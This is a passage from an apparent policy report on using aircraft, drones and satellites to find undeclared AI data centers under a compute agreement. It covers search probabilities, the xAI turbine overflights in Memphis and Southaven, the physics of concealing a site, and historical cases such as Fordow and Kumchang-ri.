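| Crewed airplane | Long range, several heavy sensors, a crew that can redirect them | Needs an airfield, and observers tire |
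| Helicopter | Hovers, flies low, can land inspectors at a site | Slow, with a short range |
| Small drone | Gives a close and steady view of one site | Short range, sensitive to weather |
| High-altitude drone | Can stay over a region for days | Needs a bigger lens to make up for its height |
| Balloon or airship | Steady, quiet, long endurance | Slow, vulnerable to storms, and free balloons drift |

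Crewed airplanes are well suited to a wide search because someone on board can notice an odd building, switch to a sharper lens and ask for another pass, if the rules allow it. An observed state may prefer drones because they have no crew on board to do this. A drone records only what its sensor points at, so it collects less unrelated information, and a small one has few places to hide an instrument.

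Flying higher has advantages, but a thermal camera then needs a larger lens to resolve the same detail. By 1990 Boeing had demonstrated Condor, a drone that could stay above 65,000 feet, or about 20 km, for several days. From that height, a 5 cm thermal lens would resolve only 5 m, no better than a satellite. A 30 cm lens would improve that to 0.8 m, which is feasible, but the instrument would be larger and more expensive.

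In January and February 1956, the US Strategic Air Command launched 516 balloons from Europe to drift across the Soviet Union and China with automatic cameras, in a project called GENETRIX. The Americans recovered fewer than one in ten. These brought back almost 14,000 pictures covering about 8 percent of the two countries, at a resolution of roughly 7 m. The pictures were good for making maps but disappointed military analysts, who first had to work out where each balloon had been. A tethered balloon avoids that problem and could watch the edge of a suspected site while inspectors travel to it.

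### Searching a whole country

An infrared sensor at 5,000 feet (1.5 km) can cover a strip 5 km wide, according to an aircraft vendor's figure quoted by the Office of Technology Assessment. At 700 km/h, an airplane with such a sensor would cover 3,500 square kilometers an hour. One pass over China's roughly 9.6 million square kilometers would take about 2,700 flight hours, not counting turns, overlap between strips, bad weather or the trip from the airfield. Ten airplanes each flying eight hours a day could finish in five weeks. To keep a resolution of 0.7 m across the strip, each sensor would have to record at least 7,000 points on every line, and analysts or software would have to check them all.

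An agreement would probably permit much less flying than that. In its example for the Soviet Union, the Office assumed 50 flights a year of 3,000 nautical miles (5,600 km) each. If each flight covered a strip 5 km wide, a year of flights would cover 1.4 million square kilometers, or about 14 percent of China, so covering the whole country once would take seven years.

Analysts can also miss a site that an aircraft has flown over. Search theorists therefore use an effective sweep width, which is the width of the strip multiplied by the average chance of spotting a target inside it. If analysts notice 60 percent of the data centers in a 5 km strip, the effective width is 3 km. During the Second World War, analysts found that aircraft hunting German submarines achieved only about half the expected sweep width, even after allowing for the time the submarines spent underwater, and attributed the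 difference to human factors.

The coverage factor, *c*, is the effective width multiplied by the distance flown and divided by the area of the territory. If the flights are scattered at random, the chance of finding a given site is

P = 1 − e^(−c)

This gives 63 percent for *c* = 1 and 86 percent for *c* = 2. Perfectly coordinated flights would raise the probability to *c* itself, up to a maximum of 100 percent. One full pass over China with a 60 percent chance of noticing each site has *c* = 0.6, so the probability of finding a particular data center would lie between 45 and 60 percent.

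Data centers differ from mobile missiles in two ways that affect these numbers. First, they stay where they are, so a strip that has been searched properly stays searched until someone builds there. Second, an analyst who mistakes a data center for a warehouse in March will probably make the same mistake in June. The formula treats every look as a fresh chance, which is reasonable for a truck that may be in the open one day and in a forest the next. For a data center, a second pass with the same sensor adds less than the formula implies, so it is better to use a different sensor. The Office of Technology Assessment gives the example of a camera that covers 4 miles with an 80 percent chance of detection and a radar that covers 8 miles with a 40 percent chance. Each has a sweep width of 3.2 miles. Their combined sweep width is 5.1 miles, provided that they miss targets for unrelated reasons.

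A search that finds nothing still provides some evidence that there is no hidden site, and Bayes' rule can quantify it. Suppose observers think there is a 20 percent chance that a party has a hidden site, and their search had a 60 percent chance of finding the site if it exists. If they find nothing, the probability that the party has one falls to (0.2 × 0.4) ÷ (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8), or about 9 percent.

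The Office concluded that aerial monitoring would need considerable prior information to contribute much. In its examples, a Soviet missile train had to stay on the country's 68,000 nautical miles of railroad, so one flight along the tracks had about a 4 percent chance of seeing it. The chance fell to 0.06 percent for a truck-mounted missile that could leave the road, because it might be almost anywhere. High-voltage lines could similarly narrow a search for large data centers, since a site of tens of megawatts needs either a connection to them or its own power plant. Parshall maps American industrial sites with an average load of at least 150 MW, reasoning that each could mask about 30 MW of undeclared computing. Observers with such a list could fly to those sites and skip most of the country.

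Even a very large object can escape notice if nothing indicates where to look. American satellites could image the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, which was covered by the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but it went undetected for many months because the satellites' managers had no reason to examine that area.

Aircraft were once much cheaper than satellites. The Office estimated that airborne photography cost $10 per square mile, or about $4 per square kilometer, and that pictures from a proposed news satellite would cost roughly $300 per square mile, or $116 per square kilometer. Satellite images now start at around $15 per square kilometer, while general prices have more than doubled since 1991, so most of the difference has disappeared. Satellites also need no permission to fly over a country, so they are better for a first look at all of it.

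It therefore makes sense to use satellites first, then aircraft, then inspectors. Canada has long used the first two steps against ships that dump oil. Handan-Nader, Ho and Liu (2020) describe a program, funded by the Canadian Space Agency from 2002, in which analysts identify suspected spills in satellite images and pass the locations to surveillance aircraft in real time. Prosecutors have used the resulting evidence successfully in court. Data centers don't move, so the handover could be slower, but analysts would have more trouble choosing targets from satellite images, because a data center is harder to distinguish from a warehouse than an oil slick is from the sea.

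### The flights over xAI's power plants

Two recent investigations used aircraft to examine sites whose locations were already known. Both concerned gas turbines that xAI ran without air permits to power its data centers around Memphis.

The first began with ordinary aerial photographs of the Colossus site in Memphis, which the Southern Environmental Law Center obtained with the help of SouthWings, an organization that arranged the flights. The center released the images on April 9, 2025. They showed 35 turbines with a combined capacity of 422 MW, nearly double the number previously known and more than xAI had applied to run. The city's mayor, Paul Young, then said the company had told him that most of them were idle. *Elon Musk’s xAI accused of pollution over Memphis supercomputer*, published by e-mc2.gr, quotes him as saying, "There are 35, but there are only 15 that are on," and reports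 that he said the rest were in storage on the site.

A photograph can't easily show whether a turbine is running, because a stored one looks much the same. Days later the groups flew again, this time with a handheld thermal camera. According to Southern Environmental Law Center's *Resistance to Elon Musk's xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger*, 33 of the 35 turbines were giving off significant heat. Some might have been cooling down after a recent shutdown, but they would still have been running shortly before the flight, so the claim that 20 were in storage was wrong or had quickly gone out of date.

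The second case was in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI had parked 27 turbines to supply Colossus 2, its next data center, across the state line. The turbines were still on their delivery trailers and had a combined capacity of nearly 500 MW, according to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities*. Fence fabric and trees hid most of the plant from the road, according to Scientific American. Evan Simon, a reporter for the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight, flew a rented thermal drone over the trees in late January 2026 and found at least 15 turbines running.

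Simon's interview with Gillies about the flight, in *Inside the reporting*, shows how much a short inspection can depend on local conditions. He needed a drone license and many hours of practice. He first tried to fly from a nearby park, but the ceiling of the controlled airspace was too low for him to see over the trees. Flying from the roadside outside the plant was legal, but he expected security guards to interrupt him there. A homeowner across the street eventually let him use her backyard. A winter storm then delayed the trip, and the drone sat in a hotel storeroom for nearly a week. When he took off under clear skies, the hot exhaust stacks were obvious as soon as the drone cleared the trees.

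Counting the running turbines took more work. Simon showed the images to three experts, including a former head of air enforcement at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), before Floodlight published the figure of 15. Emails between xAI's consultants and state regulators confirmed that 27 turbines were on the site. Public records showed that 18 of them had been in use since at least November, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. The drone's count may be lower because some turbines were off during the flight. Simon told the journalism network GIJN that Floodlight chose not to hire an aerial imaging firm partly because it wanted to control the images' chain of custody. Inspectors under an agreement would have the same concern, because an accused government would question where the pictures came from.

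The images did not settle whether the turbines were legal. Mississippi's regulators agreed that the turbines were running but said that turbines on trailers needed no permit during a temporary period, while the EPA's published position was that they did need one. An AI agreement could lead to a similar dispute if its text was unclear about which facilities a party had to declare.

HotSat-1 had failed more than a year before the Memphis flights, and HotSat-2 reached orbit two months after the Southaven flight, so SatVu had no satellite in service for either. HotSat-2 could probably now detect whether such a plant was hot. Its images might also show how many turbines were running, depending on how far apart they stood.

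Both cases are good evidence that aircraft can inspect a known site, but almost no evidence that they can find a hidden one. The investigators already knew where to go, and anyone near the Southaven plant could hear that something was running. Turbine exhaust is also unusually easy to detect because it is hundreds of degrees hotter than the air, whereas a data center's cooling equipment may be only 10 or 20 degrees warmer. The Southaven power plant was in a different state from the chips it supplied, so the images revealed nothing about the computing. American rules permitted the flights, but an airspace ceiling still ruled out one launch site. The company had built a fence to keep out people on the ground, but it had left the turbines in the open air and done nothing to disguise their heat.

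## How a facility can be concealed from the air

xAI left its turbines in the open, but a state that was breaking an agreement would probably take more care. Active concealment is a deliberate effort to remove, disguise or move the features that give a facility away. Koopmanschap and Barten rate aerial surveillance as partly effective against a concealed site of 100,000 H100-equivalents, and as ineffective at 10,000 or fewer. They offer no calculation for these ratings and describe concealment as under-investigated. Physics sets some limits on it, however, and intelligence agencies have spent decades looking for hidden nuclear sites.

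The methods in the published literature fall into four kinds:

| Kind of concealment | Example | Effect on a search |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a signature | A building with no fans in the open | Observers lose one clue and must rely on others |
| Moving a signature | Heat that leaves through a lake | The clue still exists but no longer points to the building |
| Disguising the site | A data center that passes for a factory | Observers see the site but misjudge it |
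| Hiding the construction | Excavation that passes for mining | Observers miss the stage at which images reveal most |

A builder can make a facility's signature fainter, move it, disguise the site, or combine these methods. A better sensor may detect a faint or relocated signature, but it helps less against a disguise, because observers can already see the site and have misidentified it.

Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising against visual concealment, because computing hardware gives off heat that is difficult to mask. However, they list pumping the heat into a large body of water as one way to evade remote sensing. A river, for example, can carry away the heat that a facility still gives off when it is hidden under a roof or camouflage net.

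### Where ten megawatts of heat can go

A builder can move heat or dilute it but cannot destroy it. The amount that a stream of air or water carries away is

heat per second = mass per second × specific heat × rise in temperature

Air has a specific heat of about 1,005 joules per kilogram per degree Celsius and weighs about 1.2 kg per cubic meter. To remove 10 MW of heat, the output of roughly 10,000 H100s, with air that warms by 10°C, fans must move about 830 cubic meters a second. Water has a specific heat of about 4,190, so removing the same heat with the same temperature rise takes only 240 kg of water, or about a quarter of a cubic meter, each second.

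Air leaving at 5 meters a second would need 166 square meters of openings, or a square 13 meters on each side, while water carrying the same heat at 2 meters a second would fit in a pipe 40 cm across. Water makes it much easier to move heat out of a building, but the builder needs somewhere to release that heat. In a river that carries 100 cubic meters a second, 10 MW would raise the temperature by 0.02°C, far too little to notice. In a stream with a hundredth of that flow, the rise would be 2.4°C.

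Diluting the heat so that the air warms by only 1°C makes the outlets harder to pick out in a thermal image, but the fans must then move 8,300 cubic meters of air a second through openings ten times as large. Evaporation removes the heat with far less water, about 4 kg a second, but it needs cooling towers, which can produce visible plumes in cold weather. A tank can store heat only for a while, because one day's output from a 10 MW site would warm about 20,000 tonnes of water, or eight Olympic swimming pools, by 10°C.

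Warm air is hard to see from above, so an aircraft must look for the warm outlet it leaves through. Clear air is nearly transparent to a thermal camera, which mainly records the temperature of surfaces such as grilles and fan housings. Another possible clue is shimmer, the wavering of a background seen through warm air. *Characterization of Underground Facilities* (Happer, Cornwall and colleagues, 1999), a study for the Pentagon's research agency, calculated that an observer on the ground could detect shimmer from 3 km away with a lens 6 cm across, provided the background was several kilometers behind the vent. From overhead, the background is the ground a few meters below the warm air, so it appears to shift very little. With the same lens 3 km up and 5 m between the air and the ground, the study's formula gives a shift of about a sixth of the smallest detail the lens can resolve.

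### A data center that passes for something else

Teague and colleagues consider it easier to disguise a facility as an ordinary industrial building than to put it underground or underwater. Equipment can arrive in ordinary shipments, the staff attract no attention, and the construction looks like any other. The site still needs cooling equipment and a power supply, but observers may photograph both without realizing that they serve a data center.

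Disguise works better when there are many similar sites. Cryptocurrency mines closely resemble data centers because they use rows of specialized processors that run day and night. A thermal image that SatVu (2025) released of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, shows cooling systems and substations, much as an image of an AI site would. But Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of only 137 such mines, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, and inspectors could visit all of them. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals also draw power steadily, and if a data center passed for one of these, inspectors would have many more sites to check.

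A cheater might also truthfully declare that the building is a data center but lie about the chips inside, which no aircraft can see. Scher and Thiergart point out that some data centers run governments' classified networks, so inspecting them could be politically difficult.

A data center's heat is harder to detect beside a much larger heat source, such as a power plant. Wasil and colleagues mention placing a data center in a power plant, mainly as a way to evade energy monitoring. A nuclear plant that generates 1,000 MW of electricity discards about 2,000 MW of heat, so a 10 MW data center would add 0.5 percent to that heat, and 100,000 H100s drawing 150 MW would add 7.5 percent. Epoch AI's estimates of power from cooling equipment are often off by more than 7.5 percent, even at undisguised sites. Observers would therefore have to notice the extra building or its separate cooling equipment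 rather than rely on the plant's total heat.

Disguising a data center adds relatively little to construction costs, but the cover must be convincing. A fake warehouse needs truck traffic, and a fake paper mill needs deliveries of wood or pulp. If the cover is a real business, some of its employees may wonder what is in the next hall. Suppliers could also reveal the site, because a data center needs many specialized components besides chips. Baker and colleagues suggest using suppliers' public statements and confidential documents to look for hidden sites.

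Observers are more likely to detect a disguised site once it is running than during construction. A foundation could belong to almost any business, but a supposed warehouse that gives off several megawatts of heat on a winter night needs an explanation. Even then, the flight can only show that the building does not fit its declared use.

### Underground sites

Some companies openly run data centers underground. TeckNexus' *Underground AI Data Centers* describes sites in bunkers, mines and mountains, and Area Development's *Peek a Boo Data Centers* (2025) presents building underground or underwater as a response to AI's demand for land and electricity. These sites show that computers can work underground, but they are poor evidence of whether a data center can be hidden there, because their owners advertise them and have no reason to conceal the entrances or power lines.

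Building underground hides the data hall, but the rock absorbs little of its heat. If the tunnel walls stay 20°C warmer than the surrounding granite, after a year each square meter would conduct away only about 5 watts, so a 10 MW site would need nearly two square kilometers of wall. The heat must therefore leave through vents or water pipes. An observer can look for these outlets, and for entrances, a power connection, a road, guards and heaps of excavated rock.

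An underground 10 MW hall with 2,000 square meters of floor and a 5 m ceiling requires digging out 10,000 cubic meters of rock. At the same density, 150 MW of computing would need 150,000 cubic meters, not counting tunnels and machinery rooms, and the rock takes up more space once broken. Using an existing mine avoids most of this digging. Teague and colleagues expect a state to present the work as mining or civil engineering and to generate power off the grid.

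An underground site costs more than a disguised factory because of the excavation and ventilation, but technicians can still walk in and replace a cable. New excavation is usually easier to see than the finished site, although its purpose may be unclear. An old mine may need little visible construction, so observers would do better to look for heat once the chips are running.

Happer and colleagues concluded that overhead images may help to find an underground facility and assess the activity around it, but do not readily reveal its function. One other instrument they considered was a gravity gradiometer, which measures how gravity changes from place to place and can respond to an empty space in the rock. They estimated that an instrument 100 m above the ground could detect a long tunnel 10 m wide at a depth of 45 m, but they rated the prospects as uncertain. An aircraft would have to fly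 very low, which is difficult in mountains, and any cavity it detected might not be a data center.

Hundreds of people searched for North Korean tunnels under the demilitarized zone, using drilling rigs, seismic sensors and aerial photographs, and found four between 1974 and 1990. Defectors indicated that North Korea had completed about a dozen by the 1970s. North Korea had fired artillery nearby to mask the vibrations from blasting. Defectors were the most important source of information, and the searchers used instruments mainly to find the tunnels' exact locations.

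The Korean tunnel record probably understates the chance of finding a large data center, because the tunnels didn't have comparable heat to remove or need tens of megawatts of electricity. But the searchers controlled the ground at the southern end and could drill hundreds of feet into it, which observers in an aircraft could not do. Happer and colleagues judged structures more than 30 m down especially hard to find even with access on the ground.

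### Underwater sites

The sea hides a building completely and provides plenty of cooling water. Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could use the sea to conceal a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents. Newer and denser chips could raise the run's power draw from 150 MW to 200 MW.

Existing underwater data centers are far smaller than this cluster would be. Microsoft's Project Natick placed a steel cylinder with 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. It drew 240 kW and contained no graphics processors. In China, the company Highlander operates commercial modules about 35 m deep off Hainan, with roughly 400 servers in each. Teague and colleagues assume 2 MW per pod, which is more than any independently verified underwater pod has drawn. At that power, the cluster would need 75 to 100 pods covering 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed.

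They then estimated how much the cluster would warm the surface. If a current carries the heat away through a layer of well-mixed water, the rise is

temperature rise = heat per second ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of cluster × depth of mixing)

Seawater has a heat capacity of about 4 million joules per cubic meter per degree Celsius. Sea-surface temperature varies naturally by 0.3 to 0.5°C in the steadier ocean basins, so 0.3°C is taken as the most a cluster could warm the water and stay hidden. In a deliberately unfavorable case, the cluster produces 200 MW of heat, is only 100 m wide and warms only the top 10 m of water. The warming would still stay below 0.3°C if the current exceeded 0.17 meters a second, and coastal currents are usually well above that. At half a meter a second, the water would warm by 0.1°C.

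The heat would be easiest to see in calm water, such as a sheltered inlet or a lake. In a lake where wind moves the water at only 0.005 meters a second, a 150 MW cluster 300 m wide would warm the surface by about 0.7°C if the heat mixed through all 35 m of water. In summer, a warm surface layer can limit mixing to the top 10 m, and the surface would then warm by about 2.4°C.

Satellites have tracked warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant up to 100 km from its outlet. But the plant generates about 5,900 MW of electricity, so it discards roughly 60 to 80 times as much heat as the hypothetical cluster, and it does so at a concentrated point on the surface. Teague and colleagues doubt that HotSat-2 would do much better against a submerged site, because measuring sea temperature accurately requires a correction for water vapor that its single mid-wave band cannot provide.

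The analysis covers thermal satellites but not thermal cameras on aircraft. An aircraft could fly below cloud and compare neighboring patches of water in one image without needing their exact temperatures. The 0.3°C limit describes variation in whole ocean basins, so a smaller warm patch that stayed in the same place over several flights might still stand out. But currents, tides and river water also create such patches, and someone would first have to choose a stretch of coast to search.

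Aircraft could also listen for the cluster's transformers by dropping sonobuoys, which are floating microphones that send sound back by radio. Transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the power supply. Teague and colleagues estimate that a sonobuoy could hear the cluster from 5 to 20 km away, so aircraft would usually have to drop it inside the territorial sea, the 22 km belt of water along a state's coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so observers would probably need sonar images from an underwater vehicle to confirm that the source is a data center.

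Maintenance is the main difficulty for anyone building a data center underwater. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 H100s would have an interruption about every half hour. To fix many network faults, somebody has to unplug, clean or replace a connector. Natick's servers failed at an eighth of the rate of servers on land, which Microsoft attributed partly to the dry nitrogen inside the cylinder, but nitrogen does not prevent faults in optical links. A state could install spare chips and duplicate connections, which would be expensive and take time, but it would still have to send ships if the spares ran out.

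Spreading out the pods would dilute the heat but make the network harder to build, because common optical cables between racks reach only about 50 m. The builder would also need pressure vessels and power cables. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay suitable cables. Satellites can monitor the shipyards and track the ships, so construction is much easier to detect than operation. The chance to detect construction is lost if the builder laid the cables before the agreement began, or if the work passed for an ordinary commercial project.

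Teague and colleagues conclude that a state could do this but would more likely choose an underground site or a disguised industrial building, because both are easier to maintain and attract less attention during construction. The maintenance estimate is their strongest support. Their ranking covers a single large cluster, but a state might split its computing among many small sites.

### Fordow

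Iran's Fordow plant is the best-known example of a large secret installation that foreign intelligence agencies found before it was finished. Iran built it inside a mountain near Qom to enrich uranium. The United States, Britain and France revealed it publicly on September 25, 2009. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), an official called it "very heavily disguised" but said that the agencies had watched its construction for several years.

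They had a reason to look, because international inspectors were already monitoring Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz and any attempt to make bomb material there would probably have attracted attention. The official called a second, secret plant the "obvious option". An AI agreement would create a similar reason to look, because a state whose large data centers were all under inspection would have to do any cheating somewhere else.

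Images alone did not show what the mountain contained. The IAEA, the international inspectorate, later obtained commercial satellite images showing work on covered tunnel entrances from 2002 to 2004, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date*. In *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date*, Brannan used other images to date the start of construction on the enrichment plant itself to between January 2006 and June 2007, and judged that the earlier entrances were probably not yet connected with it.

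Iran said that it had taken over an existing military site and started the Fordow enrichment plant in 2007. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Summary of Report the Fordow Enrichment Plant aka Al Ghadir 1*, documents that Israeli intelligence later took from an Iranian archive contradicted this. The site had begun as part of Iran's earlier nuclear weapons program, under a project that the institute believes Western agencies and the IAEA did not know about until 2018. Satellites had recorded the entrances long before outside analysts understood their purpose.

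White House officials said they had delayed the announcement because early construction "could have multiple uses". They already had other intelligence about Iran's intentions and wanted to wait until construction was far enough along to confirm it. The National's *US sees nuclear revelations from Iran as source of leverage* reports that American agencies did not detect sensitive equipment moving into the site until 2009.

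A data center of 10 MW or more would have to remove much more heat than Fordow, which would make it easier to find. Fordow was designed for about 3,000 centrifuges, which probably needed around a megawatt or less. *Built inside a mountain and hardened against bunker-busting bombs* reports that recent satellite images show only five tunnels, a large support building and a wide security perimeter. A large data center in the same mountain would also need substantial outlets for warm air or water.

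An underground data center would give observers less time than the Fordow enrichment plant did. Work on that plant had been under way for at least two years when governments exposed it, and they believed it was still months from being able to operate. A commercial data center can be ready in 18 months, and a state that already had a suitable tunnel might need less. The chips could arrive near the end of construction. Ten thousand H100s, in 1,250 servers, would fit in a few dozen trucks, and an overhead image cannot show what a closed truck contains. Analysts faced this problem at Fordow in June 2025, when trucks gathered at the entrances shortly before American air strikes. The War Zone's *Tunnel Entrances to Iran's Fordow Nuclear Site Likely Sealed Off* inferred from the dump trucks and earth-moving machines that Iran was filling the tunnels rather than removing equipment.

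Fordow is weak evidence about how often such searches succeed, because nobody can count the secret sites that remain undiscovered. According to the White House officials, Iran was also legally required to declare the plant when construction began, although it had claimed in March 2007 that the rule no longer applied to it. A similar requirement in an AI agreement would let inspectors challenge a suspicious building before any chips arrived.

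### Kumchang-ri

At Kumchang-ri (also spelled Geumchang-ri) in North Korea, the same kinds of evidence led to a false alarm. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* reports that satellite photographs showed tunnels and pipelines under construction in 1989. American suspicions grew when analysts found that the military crew that had built the Yongbyon nuclear complex was also working there. The heaps of excavated soil suggested a space large enough for a reactor, and some analysts thought the dams and pipeline would supply its cooling water.

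North Korea said that the site was for storing food and at first demanded $300 million for access. After months of talks, a team of 14 Americans visited in May 1999 and spent two days measuring and filming the tunnels. The State Department's report, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), describes an almost fully excavated complex where most of the walls were still bare rock. The team found no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the report concluded that the tunnels were unsuitable for a plutonium reactor.

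The empty tunnel did not prove that the original suspicion was baseless. A State Department spokesman said the site was too early in construction to expect any equipment other than construction machinery, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999). Its builders might have intended to use it for something else later. A second team found the site still unfinished and empty in May 2000, according to the Washington File's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

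Analysts looking for hidden data centers could easily make the same mistake. Tunnels, a substation and pipes to a river would suit a data center, but also a mine, a military bunker or a hydroelectric project. Thermal flights could help once a site was supposed to be running. If observers saw no warm outlets at a suspected 10 MW data center on several cold nights, and no warm water entering the river, they would have good reason to doubt that it was operating, though its operators might have switched it off before an announced flight. At an unfinished site like Kumchang-ri, observers could not infer the intended use from a lack of heat.

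Removing evidence before inspectors arrived would also be easier at a data center than at a reactor. Workers can unplug servers and drive them away, whereas a reactor that has run leaves radioactive traces. The transformers, pipes and cooling plant would be harder to remove. Several megawatts of cooling capacity in an empty hall would show inspectors that the site could support computing on that scale, but they would still need other evidence that chips had been there.

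## How small a facility can be before the method fails

Fordow and Kumchang-ri were large installations, but a hidden data center could be much smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten rate the main search methods at four sizes, measured in H100-equivalents. They rate each method once for an undisguised site and once for a site whose owner actively conceals it.

| Method | Concealment | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
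|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | None | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Aircraft | None | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails |
| Electricity records | None | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails |
| Satellites | Active | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Aircraft | Active | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Electricity records | Active | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |

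Aircraft are rated above satellites in only one case, an undisguised site of 1,000 H100-equivalents. The accompanying text is more cautious about concealment. It describes a site of 100,000 as difficult to hide, but concludes that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 "cannot be ruled out".

The limit of 10,000 for undisguised sites is based only on Clymer's image classifier. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the classifier demonstrates that sites of that size can be detected, but does not establish the smallest detectable size. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have abilities not reflected in public research. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave open whether small sites are hard to find because of a fundamental limit or because nobody has yet proposed a good enough method.

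### Whether a closer look helps

The low ratings for aircraft at small sizes rest on a short argument:

1. Aircraft, like satellites, see only the outside of a building.
2. A small data center has nothing unusual on its outside.
3. Sharper pictures of an ordinary exterior therefore do not help.

Cameras cannot see through a roof, but the heat produced inside a building has to come out, so the exterior reveals something about the activity inside. A thermal camera records which outlets are warm, and repeated flights record when they are warm. Seeing only the exterior therefore limits a thermal camera less than an ordinary one.

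The claim that small sites look ordinary is true of each machine on its own, since a 1,000-chip site uses the same chillers as a hospital, but it is less convincing for the machines and the building together. Koopmanschap and Barten compare cooling towers with building size at 10,000 chips, but not at 1,000. At the same density, 1,000 chips would fill only about 200 square meters. Offices need very roughly 100 watts of cooling per square meter, so a 1 MW chiller plant would normally serve around 10,000 square meters of offices and would look out of place next to a building a fiftieth of that size. Aerial photographs would help an analyst measure this mismatch, which fits the "partly works" rating. But there would be no mismatch if the chips were in one corner of a large building.

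At 100 chips, where the only cooling equipment outside is a few ordinary condensers, no photograph is likely to settle what they serve.

### Steady heat

Measuring a building's temperature throughout the day might reveal a data center that looks like an ordinary building. Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centers may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because their chips run and need cooling constantly. They propose looking for this with infrared satellites, but an aircraft could do the same. Koopmanschap and Barten reason similarly about electricity records, where they expect a data center's high and nearly flat load to stand out.

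Parshall measures how unusual such steadiness is using the load factor, a building's average electricity use divided by its peak. A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5, while a data center that runs around the clock is close to 1. Of 796 metered buildings that averaged at least 50 kW, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. In a computer model of American commercial buildings, the share was about 7.5 in 492,000. About 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kW. Applying the metered share to all of them gives about 7,000 steady buildings, and the model's share gives about 15. The metered buildings are a convenience sample, and simulated buildings probably behave more regularly than real ones, so the true number could be anywhere between the two.

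An aircraft measures how steadily a facility uses power less well than a smart meter does. A chiller's outlet warms and cools with the weather, so analysts would have to compare its temperature with that of its surroundings. A thermal camera does not record airflow, so a large plant with fast fans can look like a small one. An aircraft might also pass only four times a year, whereas a smart meter takes a reading every 15 minutes or every hour.

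Steady heat is therefore a good reason to doubt that aircraft fail at around 1 MW, but not strong evidence that they succeed. It would also help thermal satellites, and HotSat-2 could probably show a row of chillers. Teague and colleagues consider its single infrared band unsuitable for measuring sea temperatures, but that limitation matters less when an analyst only has to compare one roof with the next. The aircraft's extra detail would be most useful for the small condensers of a 100-chip site, where the heat is also weakest.

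### Why rare sites cause false alarms

Even a good sensor performs poorly when almost every building is innocent. Suppose that one of 100,000 buildings hides a data center. A sensor flags a data center 90 percent of the time and wrongly flags 1 percent of other buildings. It will probably flag the right building, but it will also flag about 1,000 wrong ones. The chance that any particular flagged building is the hidden site is

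0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.01 × 99,999) ≈ 0.09 percent

or about one in 1,100. For half of the alarms to be real, the sensor could wrongly flag only about one building in 110,000.

Cueing shortens the list of sites before the sensor is used, which changes the result. The table uses the same sensor throughout and assumes that the hidden site is on the list.

| Buildings on the list | Expected false alarms | Chance that a flagged building is the hidden site |
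|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.09% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 8% |
| 100 | 1 | 48% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 91% |

A tip, a delivery record or a list of steady electricity users could provide the cue. But a short list helps only if it includes the site. If there is a 70 percent chance that it does, the chance of finding the site falls from 90 to 63 percent.

Electricity companies already rely on cueing to catch thieves. Parshall reports that the Spanish company Endesa found theft in about 17 percent of its 428,000 inspections in 2024, and that the Texas company CenterPoint confirms 50 to 60 percent of the cases it visits. Inspectors looking for hidden chips should expect a lower success rate because electricity theft is far more common.

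The number of innocent lookalikes also depends on the agreement. A reader replying to Koopmanschap and Barten's online summary, *Is a pause enforceable? New paper out* (2026), pointed out that some proposed pauses would stop research but still let people use existing models. Many lawful data centers would then keep running, so heat and activity alone would not be suspicious. A low limit also creates lookalikes, because if the limit is 16 H100s, a company lawfully running 12 looks the same from the air as one illegally running 17.

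### Many small sites instead of one

A cheater might not need a large site. In ordinary training, the chips exchange updates to the model after every batch of data, so developers put them in one building with very fast connections. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model on many batches, for example 50, before the sites exchange and average their changes. Google researchers introduced an influential version, called DiLoCo, in 2023.

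In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) use "distributed" for training across several clusters and "decentralised" for training by a community of volunteers. They warn that both could make computing harder to detect and shut down. For an aerial search, clusters under one owner are the greater concern, because that owner can choose the size of every site.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models this kind of evasion and concludes that a developer could exceed every existing or proposed training limit while keeping each site below every proposed monitoring threshold. The danger comes from linking the sites, since one such site would achieve little by itself. At 40 percent of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would complete about 4 × 10^23 operations in two years, less than half of the 10^24 at which the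 draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues bans training.

The evidence is stronger for small runs than for large ones. The largest published run of this type that Rahman found used 4.8 × 10^23 operations. The model extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 copies of an AI model to networks with up to 250 times as many. Rahman considers the conclusion about crossing the limits robust, but considers the exact figures above 10^26 operations substantially uncertain.

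Developers also have lawful reasons to improve distributed training. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) recommends it as a way for European countries to combine data centers that are individually too small to train the most advanced models. So finding that several sites exchange training updates would not show that they were breaking an agreement.

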